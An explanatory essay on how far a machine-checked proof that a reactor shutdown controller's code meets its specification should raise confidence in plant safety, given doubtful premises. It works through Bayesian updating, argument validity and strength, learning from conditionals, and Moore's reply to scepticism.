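# When a proof with doubtful premises raises confidence in safety

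## What a proof of safety proves and what it assumes

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program or device has a stated property. It began as a research subject and is now used in industry. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty verified systems in real use, including compilers, an airport shuttle, fighter-aircraft software and a computer system at a nuclear power station. Such a proof is about a mathematical description of the system. It applies to the real system only if certain premises (engineers often call them assumptions) are true, including that the description is accurate. People rarely know that all the premises are true, so even a flawless proof that a system is safe leaves open how much more confident anyone should be after learning of it.

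A small example makes the premises easier to see. An emergency shutdown controller is a computer that monitors the temperature of a plant's coolant and cuts off the heat when the coolant gets too hot. The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario has two computer-controlled shutdown systems, which engineers redesigned in the 1990s using mathematical specifications from the start. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, report that one of the computers has 84 inputs, 27 outputs and 40,000 lines of code, including comments. Galois' *High Assurance Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Safety (HARDENS)* describes another controller, a reactor trip system that the company developed as a demonstration for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The controller in the example is invented and much simpler. It has one thermometer, one output wire and about a page of code,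 and its makers have a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification.

### From the wish to the running device

The owners want the plant to shut down in time, but a proof needs a mathematical definition of "in time". So the engineers write a requirement that the heat source be off within two seconds whenever the coolant reaches 500.3 kelvin. Those numbers come from a calculation of how fast the plant heats up and how much heat it can withstand. The first premise is that a plant that meets this requirement is safe. That premise is false if a pump can fail and leave the core overheating while the water around the thermometer stays cool, because the controller could then meet its requirement throughout the accident.

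The requirement is about coolant and heat, but the program receives only a number. This is normal, because requirements concern the environment around a machine and not directly the machine itself, as Jackson points out in *The meaning of requirements*. In Lawford and Wassyng's example, a sensor turns 500.3 kelvin into 3.4 volts, and a converter turns 3.4 volts into 2,785 on a scale of 4,096 steps. The engineers can then write a specification, the formal statement of what the software should do: if the input is 2,785 or more, switch the trip output on before the end of the current cycle. The step from requirement to specification adds a second premise, that the thermometer, the converter and the output relay all behave as the engineers think they do. If the thermometer reads ten degrees low, the plant trips late even though the software meets its specification.

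The Darlington team wrote this chain as an equation, using a scheme by the computer scientists Parnas and Madey:

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

The sign ∘ means "after", so the right-hand side is read from right to left. IN takes the temperature to the number 2,785. SOF, the software, takes that number to an output signal, and OUT takes the signal to a state of the heat source. REQ goes from the temperature to the heat source in one step, as the requirement demands. Once all four functions are written down, checking the equation is ordinary mathematics. But IN and OUT are descriptions of a thermometer and a relay, and mathematics cannot show that the descriptions fit the hardware in the plant.

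To prove anything about the code, the engineers also need a mathematical model of what each instruction does, and perhaps of the processor underneath. The third premise is that the real code on the real machine behaves like the model. It can fail if the compiler, which translates the source code for the processor, translates it wrongly. CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, addresses that risk. The premise can also fail in memory, because models usually let a cell change only when the program writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point to row-hammer attacks, in which rapid access to some memory cells flips the contents of their neighbours. If the model has no clock, the engineers can prove that the trip signal comes before the end of the cycle, but somebody still has to establish that a cycle lasts ten milliseconds and not ten seconds. At Darlington the engineers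 used a theorem prover for roughly 70 per cent of the more than 200 functional blocks and argued the rest by hand, including timing constraints.

The engineers then build the proof in a proof assistant, a program for writing formal proofs that checks every step against the rules of a logic. In many proof assistants, a small core called the kernel does all the checking, and it is small enough for people to examine closely. Nobody then has to trust whoever wrote the proof. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of code for Microsoft's cryptographic library with 237,000 lines in the proof assistant Lean. They could leave most of the proof-writing to AI agents because the Lean kernel checks the result.

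They do have to trust the kernel, so the fourth premise is that the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows. The effort to verify open-source libraries discussed in *Pre-QED* (2026) requires trust in the proof checker, the compiler behind it, and the operating system and hardware on which it runs. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) says that non-specialists tend to worry about this premise most, but he ranks it last among the live hazards.

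Finally, the fifth premise is that the installed system matches the one in the proof and continues to match it. Somebody must compile the version that the proof covers, load it into the controller, connect the thermometer's cable to the right terminal and keep the cabinet from overheating. Careful teams state such conditions even when they look obvious. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a list of premises for a verified operating-system kernel, includes the premise that the hardware works within its operating conditions and that nobody has tampered with it.

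A proof's trusted computing base is the hardware, software and tools that the proof assumes work correctly. For the controller, these are the thermometer, the converter, the relay, the processor, the compiler, and the proof checker together with the computer that ran it. The proof also assumes that the requirement and the specification are right, and either can be wrong even when every component works. Ho and colleagues therefore leave three questions for human reviewers after the kernel has finished: whether the specification is the right one, whether the proved properties are the right ones for this code, and what the results assume.

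Premises also differ in what anyone can do about them. Murray and van Oorschot separate environmental assumptions, which the people running a system can make true, from domain hypotheses, which they cannot. The plant's operators can recalibrate the thermometer every month. About an undiscovered design flaw in the processor they can do very little, except test the device and hope that the flaw shows itself. (Security proofs have a further kind, assumptions about what an attacker is able to do.)

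### A valid argument can have false premises

Logicians have had words for this situation for a long time. By the definitions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and all of its premises are in fact true. One of the encyclopedia's examples starts from the premises that every toaster is made of gold and that anything golden is a time machine, and concludes that every toaster is a time machine. That argument is valid, and nobody should believe a word of it. (The soundness of a proof checker is a separate notion, with an unlucky overlap of vocabulary.)

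A proof assistant checks validity more reliably than any human referee, but it cannot check whether the premises fit the world. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a clear example. AI coding agents wrote a collection of security software, and an automatic prover proved all 49,280 proof obligations, the small statements into which the tool divides the task. In the component that implemented SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had put two fields in the wrong order in the formula for the session keys. The opening handshake appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. None of the proofs contained an error. For that component, the obligations covered only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows, and nobody had specified the order of the fields.

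Some critics have concluded that the idea of proving programs correct is confused. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that deductive proof can apply to an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not to a program that causes things to happen in a physical machine. Many computer scientists objected strongly, but the most useful reply came from a logician, Barwise, who accepted part of the complaint in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He wrote that the theorems are true if the axioms are, and that there is usually no way to prove that the axioms are true. He called forgetting this and mistaking the model for the thing itself the Fallacy of Identification. But bridge-builders and physicists also depend on assumptions they usually can't prove, and their conclusions can still deserve deep conviction. If Fetzer's argument counted against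 verified programs, it would count against applied mathematics generally. Barwise seems right about that. Since a proof cannot deliver certainty about a machine, his reply shifts the discussion to how good the reasons are for trusting a particular model.

Murray and van Oorschot make the same distinction in different words. A proof is a deductive statement about a model, while a claim that a real system is secure is inductive and rests on observation. No event in the plant could therefore refute the controller's proof. If the plant overheats, the theorem about the model stays true, and the investigators will look for the premise that failed.

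A false premise does not show that a system is unsafe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. Suppose the thermometer reads ten degrees high. The second premise is then false and the proof no longer applies to the plant, but the plant is still safe because the controller trips early, although this is expensive.

### Credence, evidence and the letters A, K and C

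An argument is either valid or invalid, but an inspector can trust a thermometer to a greater or lesser degree. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an inspector who is 80 per cent confident that the thermometer is accurate has a credence of 0.8 in its accuracy, which leaves a doubt of 0.2. The credence describes the inspector's knowledge, since the thermometer itself is either accurate or not. Rushby interprets probabilities the same way when an assessor has to judge one particular program, as expressing uncertainty about the world that more evidence can reduce.

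We can calculate how much evidence should reduce the credence in a fault. Suppose the inspector knows the maker's record and thinks that one in ten of its controllers has a coding fault. The inspector's prior, the credence in a fault before new evidence comes in, is then 0.1. The inspector tests a controller, and it passes. A controller without a fault always passes this test, and a faulty one passes two times in ten. This second figure is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true, and is written P(pass | fault) = 0.2.

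Now imagine 100 such controllers. The 90 good ones all pass, and so do 2 of the 10 faulty ones. Of the 92 that pass, 2 have a fault, so the inspector's credence in a fault should drop from 0.1 to 2/92, or about 0.02. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation, for any hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

With a fault as H and a pass as E, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.92, which again gives about 0.02. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this update in two steps. The first sets the credence of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, and the second scales up all the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. Here the first step removes the eight faulty controllers that would have failed the test, and the second keeps the other 92 in the same proportions.

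Three letters are enough to put the controller's proof in these terms.

- K is the proved fact about the artefact: the controller's code meets its specification in the model.
- A is the statement that all the premises are true, the five above and any others that nobody has thought of.
- C is the claim that the real system is safe: the plant shuts down in time whenever it has to.

The inspector sees only that a checker accepted a proof of K, and the checker might have erred. The simplest approach is to treat K as settled and count this small doubt as a doubt about A, which already includes the assumption that the checker is sound.

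A and K together imply C, so P(C | A and K) = 1, but K alone does not imply C. This difference resembles the distinction Rushby draws, following the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, between correct software and perfect software. Correct software meets its requirements, while perfect software never fails, however long it runs. Calling a program perfect also means judging that its requirements were the right ones. The engineers proved something like correctness, but the people who live near the plant care whether the software is perfect.

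An inspector who learns K can rule out every possibility in which the code departs from its specification. In the possibilities that remain, the plant is safe if A is true. If some premise is false, the plant is safe in some cases and unsafe in others. How much the inspector's credence in C should rise depends on how probable the cases with a false premise were before the proof, how likely the plant is to be safe in them, and whether learning K is itself a reason to reconsider A.

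## How much a proof should change a belief

Once the inspector has learned K, the proved fact about the code, the credence that the plant is safe is an average over two possibilities: that A is true, and that at least one premise is false. Each counts in proportion to its probability:

P(C | K) = P(A | K) × P(C | A and K) + P(not-A | K) × P(C | not-A and K)

P(C | A and K) is 1, and two letters shorten the rest. Let a be P(A | K), the credence in the premises after the inspector learns of the proof. Let r be P(C | not-A and K), the credence that the plant is safe even if some premise is false. Both numbers take account of everything else the inspector knows, such as test results. The equation becomes

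P(C | K) = a + (1 − a)r

Suppose the inspector gives probability a = 0.9 to all the premises being true, and probability r = 0.5 to the plant being safe if a premise is false. The inspector's credence in safety is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The remaining doubt is (1 − a)(1 − r) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, because if the proof is correct, the plant can be unsafe only if a premise is false and its falsehood affects safety.

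### Why the credibility of the premises is only a lower bound

The credence in safety is at least a, because r cannot be negative, and at most 1. Reporting a alone as the confidence that the proof has earned therefore gives only the lower limit. *Modeling the Ellsberg Paradox by Argument Strength* (2017) builds a measure of argument strength on limits like these. It keeps the inference deductive, assigns probabilities to the premises, and works out the lowest and highest probabilities that the conclusion can coherently have. For the controller, these are 0.9 and 1. That range is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about r, but it is little use to a regulator who has to tell a doubt of one in ten from a doubt of one in a million.

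The lower bound can also be far too low, because proofs often assume more than safety requires. Suppose the engineers add a premise that has no bearing on safety, that the cabinet's serial number is even, and the inspector gives it a credence of 0.5. Then a falls from 0.9 to 0.45, but r rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, because in most cases where a premise is false, only the serial number premise is false. The credence in safety is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.91, which is still 0.95. A milder, more realistic example is a premise that the thermometer is accurate to a tenth of a degree in both directions, when only a low reading puts the plant at risk.

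Physicists once relied on an unsound argument that a particle accelerator was safe, though as far as anyone can tell, it was. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses the case of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. The argument was based on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. When they corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

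### Estimating a and r

Ord and colleagues say a scientific argument can fail in three ways: the background theory is inadequate, the model built on it is inadequate, or someone has made a mistake in the calculations. Based on error rates in hospital drug doses, they think a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable. A proof assistant removes almost all of that risk but does nothing about the other two. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Machine-checked arithmetic would not have helped them, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. For a verified controller, estimating a therefore mostly means judging the models of the plant, the thermometer and the processor.

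The other number, r, is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues use the same decomposition as the formula above, with a catastrophe in place of safety, and a proof of safety corresponds to their special case of a report that calls the catastrophe impossible. They consider the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is 1 − r, the hardest term to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN they supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety report had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. Even then, 1 − r would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they knew of no argument that would justify so low a figure.

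As a starting point, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) that someone who discovers that an argument is broken should move back towards what they believed before hearing it. If an election model gives the incumbent a 99.9999999 per cent chance of winning and turns out to have a bug, the reader should return to near 50 per cent. By this reasoning, r should be near the prior credence in safety, p. If r equals p, the remaining doubt is (1 − a)(1 − p), so the proof multiplies the old doubt by 1 − a. Alexander reaches the same result for the collider, where an argument that deserves 99 per cent trust can cut the probability of disaster by at most a factor of a hundred, however tiny the probability the argument gives.

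This rough guide can mislead in either direction. A false premise is often worse than the loss of an argument, since a thermometer that reads low, for example, is itself dangerous. But r also assumes that K is true, and correct code makes safety more likely, which p did not yet take into account.

### When a proof raises confidence

The proof raises the inspector's confidence if a + (1 − a)r is greater than p. Subtracting r from both sides gives a(1 − r) > p − r, and dividing by 1 − r gives the condition

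a > (p − r)/(1 − r)

If r is zero, this reduces to a > p, so the premises have to be more credible than the safety of the plant already was. But r = 0 means that any false premise would make the plant unsafe, even if the only error is a thermometer that reads ten degrees high. For any larger r, the proof can raise confidence in safety even when its premises are less credible than the prior, though this may seem odd. If the prior is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the premises need a credence above 0.8. If r is 0.8, anything above 0.5 is enough.

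The reason is easier to see if the same condition is written in terms of doubt. The doubt about the premises, 1 − a, must be smaller than (1 − p)/(1 − r). If half of premise failures are harmless, the inspector can doubt the premises almost twice as much as the safety of the plant and still gain from the proof. If r is greater than p, the proof raises confidence whatever the inspector thinks of the premises. This could happen with new and untested code, if coding faults are the main danger and the inspector would be more confident in the plant's safety just from knowing there are none.

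### The same proof for a new and a mature controller

The condition gives the direction of the change but not its size. The size depends on the inspector's credences before the proof, including how likely the plant is to be safe if the code does not meet its specification. For example, the inspector might give the code a 0.6 chance of meeting its specification in a new controller and a 0.98 chance in one that has been in service for years. If only the code is at fault, the probability that the plant is safe is 0.7 with the new controller and 0.9 with the older one. The second probability is higher because a fault that remains after years of use probably seldom matters.

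Everything else is the same for both. The premises have a credence of 0.9. If a premise is false, the plant is safe with probability 0.5 when the code is correct and 0.4 when it is not. A and K are also independent, meaning that learning one does not change the credence in the other, so a stays at 0.9 after the proof. (A real proof can shift the credence in its own premises.)

| Possibility | New: probability | New: chance of safety | Mature: probability | Mature: chance of safety |
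|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises true, code correct | 0.54 | 1 | 0.882 | 1 |
| Premises true, code faulty | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.018 | 0.9 |
| A premise false, code correct | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.5 |
| A premise false, code faulty | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

The prior probability of safety is the sum of each row's probability multiplied by its chance of safety. This is 0.54 + 0.252 + 0.03 + 0.016 = 0.838 for the new controller and 0.882 + 0.0162 + 0.049 + 0.0008 = 0.948 for the mature one. The proof removes the two rows with faulty code, which brings both controllers to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The same theorem, with equally credible premises, therefore raises confidence in safety by 11 percentage points for one plant and 0.2 for the other.

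For the mature controller, the premises have a credence of 0.9, which is lower than the 0.948 credence that the plant was safe before the proof. The proof still helps, but only barely, because the condition requires a credence in the premises above 0.896.

The prior is itself an average of the credence in safety if K is true and the credence in safety if K is false. It follows that

P(C | K) − P(C) = P(not-K) × [P(C | K) − P(C | not-K)]

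The gain in confidence is the doubt about the code multiplied by the difference that correct code makes to safety. For the new controller this is 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.67) = 0.112, and for the mature one 0.02 × (0.95 − 0.85) = 0.002. A proof adds little confidence if people were already nearly sure of what it proves, or if correct code makes little difference to safety.

Measuring the change in percentage points could exaggerate the contrast between the two controllers, since a credence of 0.948 has little room to rise. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) avoids this by scoring an argument by the log odds it would produce in someone who started at 0.5. The proof multiplies the odds that the new controller is safe by about 3.7, which would raise that person's credence to 0.79. For the mature controller the factor is 1.04, which would raise it to only 0.51. So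 the proof does carry less information about the mature controller than about the new one.

The decimals are not reliable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence to the claim that a system is safe, and finds significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can put a reliable absolute probability on such a claim. It suggests that comparisons should still be useful. The comparison between the two controllers is fairly robust. Since the difference in the square brackets cannot exceed 1, the gain cannot exceed the prior doubt about K. For the mature controller, that limits the gain to two points, whatever the values of a and r.

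In the table, doubt about the mature plant's safety before the proof is 0.052, and 0.049 of that comes from the row in which the code is correct and a premise is false. A better thermometer would therefore reduce this doubt more than a proof about the plant's code would.

### When the answer comes out below the prior

People who apply the formula to a system with a good record sometimes find that a successful proof lowers their confidence, usually because they have made a mistake with r. Suppose the new controller, still without a proof, runs for some years without an incident, and a safe plant is twenty times as likely as an unsafe one to produce such a record. By Bayes' rule, the credence in safety rises from 0.838 to 0.990. When the engineers then finish their proof, the inspector sets a at 0.9 and r at 0.5, as before, and gets 0.95, which is below 0.990.

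The error is that the prior of 0.990 includes the evidence from years of operation, but the value of 0.5 for r does not. Even if the thermometer is inaccurate, the plant has run with it for years without trouble. That record should raise r from 0.5 to about 0.95. It should also raise a, to about 0.945, because a plant with true premises and correct code is certain to be safe and so more likely to have a clean record. With those numbers, the credence after the proof is about 0.997.

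This kind of slip is easy to check for. The prior credence in safety is a weighted average of P(C | K) and P(C | not-K), so it has to lie between them. If the proof lowers that credence, learning that the code was faulty would have to raise it. In the example, the inspector's credence in K after the good record is about 0.68. With a prior of 0.990 and P(C | K) at 0.95, the probability that the plant is safe if the code is faulty would have to be 1.07. A probability can't exceed 1, so the inspector's numbers are inconsistent.

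The same prior of 0.990 and result of 0.95 could be consistent if the inspector had given the code at most a 0.2 chance of meeting its specification and thought the plant almost certain to be safe if the code didn't meet it. That would be a strange opinion about most controllers. It makes sense only where meeting the specification is evidence against safety, for example because the specification is probably wrong.

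### What validity is worth when the premises are uncertain

A long run of successful tests is not a deductively valid argument for safety, but it can change a credence a lot. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, ask why an argument needs to be valid if its premises are uncertain anyway. They treat arguing as a way of teaching someone the premises, and they measure an argument's strength by how much this changes the credence in its conclusion. On this view, strength depends on the argument's logical form, the evidence for its premises and what the listener believed before. The changes of 11 points and 0.2 points above are strengths in this sense.

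Eva and Hartmann's main result about validity uses Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for updating on evidence that makes a person more confident of a proposition but not certain of it. The person changes their credence in that proposition and keeps every credence conditional on its being true or on its being false. Eva and Hartmann prove that when someone becomes more confident in this way that the premises of a valid argument are all true, their credence in the conclusion never falls. The proof contains the same sum, a + (1 − a)r, and also shows that the credence in the conclusion changes by the increase in a times 1 − r. Suppose a technician checks the thermometer, and the inspector's credence that the premises are all true, a, rises from 0.9 to 0.95 while r stays at 0.5. The inspector's credence in safety then rises by 0.05 × 0.5, from 0.95 to 0.975.

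Invalid arguments generally lack this guarantee. One example is denying the antecedent, which has the form "if A then C; not A; therefore not C". Suppose an inspector of the new controller learns that the plant is safe if the premises are true, but also gets some evidence that a premise is false, so that a, the credence in the premises, is only 0.8. The inspector's credence in safety should rise from 0.838 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but someone who reasons by this form will conclude that the plant is less safe than they thought. Eva and Hartmann do not dismiss such arguments as fallacies. When a person learns both premises with certainty, the credence in "not C" becomes P(not-C | not-A). For a controller with proven code, this is 1 − r, where r is the probability that the plant is safe if a premise is false, so the inference from a false premise to an unsafe plant is stronger when r is lower.

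One family of invalid arguments, called hypothetico-deductive, shares the guarantee. In these arguments the conclusion implies the premises, as when a scientist infers a theory from a prediction that came true. Many tests work like this. A controller without faults always passes, so a pass can only raise the credence that it has no faults. A proof differs from such a test because it is a valid argument, so its conclusion is at least as credible as its premises taken together. The conclusion of a hypothetico-deductive argument is at most as credible as its premises, so everyone may be certain that the controller passed while many still doubt that it is free of faults.

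Engineers have adopted deductive form for much the same reason. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for writing safety cases (also called assurance cases), requires every step of reasoning to be deductive, but the premises need only be "reasonable or plausible". This puts all the doubt in the premises, where people can look for it.

The guarantee holds only if r does not change. Eva and Hartmann themselves describe an exception to the rule for modus ponens, the valid form "if A then B; A; therefore B". Suppose A has a probability of 0.1, and B has a probability of 0.9 if A is false and 0.2 if A is true. The credence in B is then 0.83. Now someone learns that A is true, and also that the probability of B given A is 0.5, higher than they had thought. Both premises have gained support, but the credence in B has dropped from 0.83 to 0.5, because learning A rules out the cases in which A is false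 and B is true.

Something similar happens when an inspector learns that a proof has succeeded. For the mature controller, the credence that A and K are both true rises from 0.882 to 0.9. Before the proof, if A and K were not both true, the plant had a 0.56 chance of being safe. If that figure had stayed the same, the credence in safety would have reached 0.956. It reaches only 0.95 because the proof rules out the cases with true premises and faulty code, in which the plant was safe nine times out of ten. So the theorem applies to a technician who checks the thermometer, but it does not guarantee that a successful proof will raise confidence, and for some systems the proof lowers it.

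### Objections to measuring strength by change in credence

Some of the criticism since 2018 concerns premises of the form "if A then B". Many philosophers doubt that such sentences are propositions with their own probability, and Eva and Hartmann offer their general claims about arguments that contain them only as conjectures. They later proposed, with Rafiee Rad, a rule for learning from such sentences, but *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals* (Günther and Trpin, 2022) gives counterexamples. In one of them, Harry sees Sue buying a ski outfit and then hears that her father will take her skiing if she passed her exam. Harry should become more confident that she passed, but the rule makes him less confident because he had thought a ski trip unlikely. This dispute does not affect the formula for a proof of safety. In that formula, "if A and K, then C" is true because A includes everything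 that has to hold for the proved fact to make the plant safe, so the inspector does not have to learn it from an uncertain source.

Hartmann himself has since turned against the measure. In *Confirmation, Coherence and the Strength of Arguments*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) object that adding an irrelevant premise doesn't lower an argument's score. "It rained, so the street is wet" scores the same as "it rained and there are no people on Mars, so the street is wet", though the second is plainly a worse argument. They also object that the measure ignores how well the premises fit together, and that the score doesn't rise when one premise supports another. They prefer to compare how well the conclusion coheres with the premises with how well it coheres with the premises' negations.

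For judging arguments as pieces of reasoning they may well be right. For judging safety, though, indifference to padding is an advantage: the premise about the serial number made the proof clumsier and the plant no more dangerous. Their own measure does badly on the two controllers. In its simplest version, with A and K as the premises, it gives the proof a strength of 0.43 in both cases, because it depends there only on the chance of safety when A and K are both false. It cannot tell the plant that gained 11 points from the plant that gained almost nothing. (Hartmann and Trpin write that a deductive argument always scores the maximum of 1. That does not hold here, since the plant can be safe even if both premises are false.)

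*Defending Classical Logic against Bayesian Measures of Argument Strength* raises a more basic objection. Strength seems to be a property of an argument, Tod writes, while a change in somebody's beliefs is a fact about that person. "Lia is smart, so Lia is smart" preserves truth perfectly but persuades nobody. Tod proposes keeping both standards, using logic to measure how well an argument preserves truth and Bayesian measures to assess how persuasive it is. This division seems sensible and fits the controllers well. The proof is equally valid for both plants, but how far it should move an inspector depends partly on what the inspector already believed.

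Hartmann and Trpin also ask why the strength of an argument matters if practical decisions depend only on the final credence. An operator deciding whether to start the plant needs only the 0.95, however much of it came from the proof. But the proof's strength matters to whoever decides whether to pay for it. The owner of the mature controller stood to gain only a fifth of a percentage point from the proof, and would probably have done better to spend the money on the thermometer.

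## When the proof counts against its premises

Validity guarantees only that an argument's premises can't all be true if its conclusion is false. Someone who learns that an argument is valid can therefore accept the conclusion or reject a premise, and they will usually reject a premise if they find the conclusion very hard to believe.

Suppose a consultant with a mathematical model of how heat moves through the plant tells the inspector that the plant would be safe without a shutdown controller. Here A is the statement that all the model's premises are true, and C is the claim that the plant is safe without a controller. The inspector knows the model only by reputation and gives A a credence of 0.5. But the inspector doubts that any plant could be safe without one, and gives C a credence of 0.05 if A is true and 0.01 if A is false. The consultant then produces a correct proof that A implies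 C.

### Learning only that A implies C

Imagine 1,000 equally likely possibilities. A is true in 500 of them, and the plant is safe in 25 of those and unsafe in 475. A is false in the other 500, and the plant is safe in 5 of those. The proof excludes the 475 possibilities in which A is true and the plant is unsafe, which leaves 525. The plant is safe in 30 of these, so the credence in C rises from 0.03 to 30/525, or 0.057. A is true in only 25 of the 525, so the credence in A falls from 0.5 to 0.048.

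The general rule needs one more letter. Let d be the prior probability that A is true and C is false. Learning that A implies C sets that probability to zero and scales up everything else:

new credence in C = P(C)/(1 − d)

new credence in A = (P(A) − d)/(1 − d)

The credence in A falls unless d is zero or A was already certain. Subtracting the old credences from the new ones shows how the two changes compare:

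(fall in A)/(rise in C) = (1 − P(A))/P(C)

For the consultant's model this ratio is 0.5/0.03, so the credence in A falls by about 17 times as much as the credence in C rises. If the inspector instead has excellent evidence for the model and starts with a credence in A of 0.99, the same proof raises the credence in C from 0.05 to 0.83 and lowers the credence in A to about the same figure.

The formula a + (1 − a)r still works here, but a has to be the credence in the premises after seeing the proof. With a = 0.048 and r = 0.01, the credence in safety is 0.057. An inspector who kept a at 0.5 would get 0.505 and conclude that a plant with no controller is more likely than not to be safe.

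Many philosophers dislike the idea that learning "if A, then C" always counts against A. *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019) traces this result to Popper and Miller and defends it. Before the proof, A could be true with or without C, and now it can be true only with C. That makes A more informative, with more ways to be wrong, and so less probable. This explanation fits the consultant's model well. The inspector gave the model even odds while supposing that it allowed the plant to overheat, and the proof shows that it doesn't.

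The rule applies only to someone who has become certain of the implication. Eva and Hartmann show what can otherwise go wrong with an example in which gold is equally likely to lie in any of four regions of a country. Given that it is in the west, the chance that it is in the south-west is one half, so a listener learns nothing new from being told that "if it is in the west, it is in the south-west" has a probability of one half. But the statement "it is not in the west, or it is in the south-west" had a probability of three quarters, and a listener who lowers that to one half will think the north-west twice as likely as before. An inspector who hears that a proof will probably succeed can make the same mistake by treating the report as a new probability for "A is false or C is true".

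### When the premises should keep their credence

Unlike the consultant's proof, a proof about the controller's code usually shows nothing about the content of its premises. Most of those premises concern hardware, and proving the program correct gives no reason to doubt that a thermometer is accurate.

Eva and colleagues discuss an example with the same structure, which Douven and Romeijn had offered as an objection to the update. Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel tomorrow. Sarah thinks it might rain, but they could sit inside. Marian then learns that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have drinks at the hotel. By the rule above, Sarah should now think rain less likely, which is absurd.

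Eva and colleagues reply that, besides the conditional, Sarah has also learned that something will prevent sitting inside if it rains. She regards this as independent of the weather. They prove that her credence in rain does not change once she takes both things she has learned into account.

For the controller, K has the same role as the wedding party. The inspector learns that the premises imply safety because the code is correct. In the earlier example of a new controller, the prior probability that the premises were true and the plant unsafe was 0.108. An inspector who used only the bare implication would lower the credence in the premises from 0.9 to 0.888 and raise the credence in safety to 0.939. Updating on K itself leaves the credence in the premises at 0.9 and raises the credence in safety to 0.95. Learning K therefore gives no reason to doubt the thermometer, provided that A and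 K are independent, which they may not be if one team wrote both the specification and the code.

Learning an implication can also make its premises more probable. This seems to happen in the earlier ski-trip example, where Harry becomes more confident that Sue passed her exam. Eva and colleagues answer that the ski outfit makes him more confident, in spite of the conditional. This is not quite satisfying, because Harry had already seen the outfit and changed his mind about the exam only when he heard the conditional. Their treatment of the hotel example suggests a better answer. Harry learns that Sue's father has made a promise, and the promise together with a pass would explain the outfit.

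So besides knowing that A implies C, the inspector has to ask what made the implication true and whether that has any bearing on A.

### Moore's reply to the sceptic

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known example of rejecting an argument's premises because its conclusion is false. A sceptic argues that nobody can tell for certain that they are not dreaming, and that a person who can't tell this doesn't know that they have hands. The sceptic concludes that nobody knows that they have hands. In *Proof of an External World* (1939), Moore held up one hand and then the other, insisted that he knew they were there, and called it absurd to suggest that he only believed it. If he was right, at least one of the sceptic's premises is false, even if he could not say which.

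The update on "A implies C" shows why this reply appeals to so many people. Suppose a student at first gives the sceptic's premises a credence of 0.7 and the conclusion, that nobody knows they have hands, a credence of 0.001. Once the student sees that the argument is valid, the credence in the conclusion rises to about 0.0033. The credence in the premises falls to 0.0033 or less, because premises can't be more probable than something they imply.

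A convinced sceptic starts with different numbers and gets a different result, so philosophers disagree about how much Moore achieved. In *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, McPherson describes one group who think Moore gives sceptics a reason to abandon their view, and another who think he helps other people defend their belief in the external world but won't persuade a sceptic.

Rejecting a premise in this way is reasonable only if there is good evidence against the conclusion. Moore's defenders usually accept that careful empirical work can overturn common sense, and engineers should accept that it can overturn their intuitions too. If the inspector doubts that a plant could be safe without a controller because similar plants have overheated within minutes, the model is probably wrong, and the consultant should look for a missing source of heat. If the doubt is mostly habit, the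 inspector should have been less sure from the start that the plant needed a controller.

### Premises that rest on the conclusion

Moore offered this proof: here are two hands, hands are external objects, and so there is an external world. The argument is valid, and almost everyone outside philosophy would grant its premises. But Wright (2002), in *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle*, remarks that everyone on first reading feels that it begs the question, and tries to explain why.

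In one of his examples, Jones marks an X on a ballot paper. This is normally good evidence that Jones has voted, and if Jones has voted, an election is taking place. But suppose the society holds practice elections about as often as real ones. Then the X is no evidence that Jones has voted unless the observer already has another reason to think the election is real. It would be silly to reason from the X to the vote and from the vote to the election, because the first step already depends on the conclusion.

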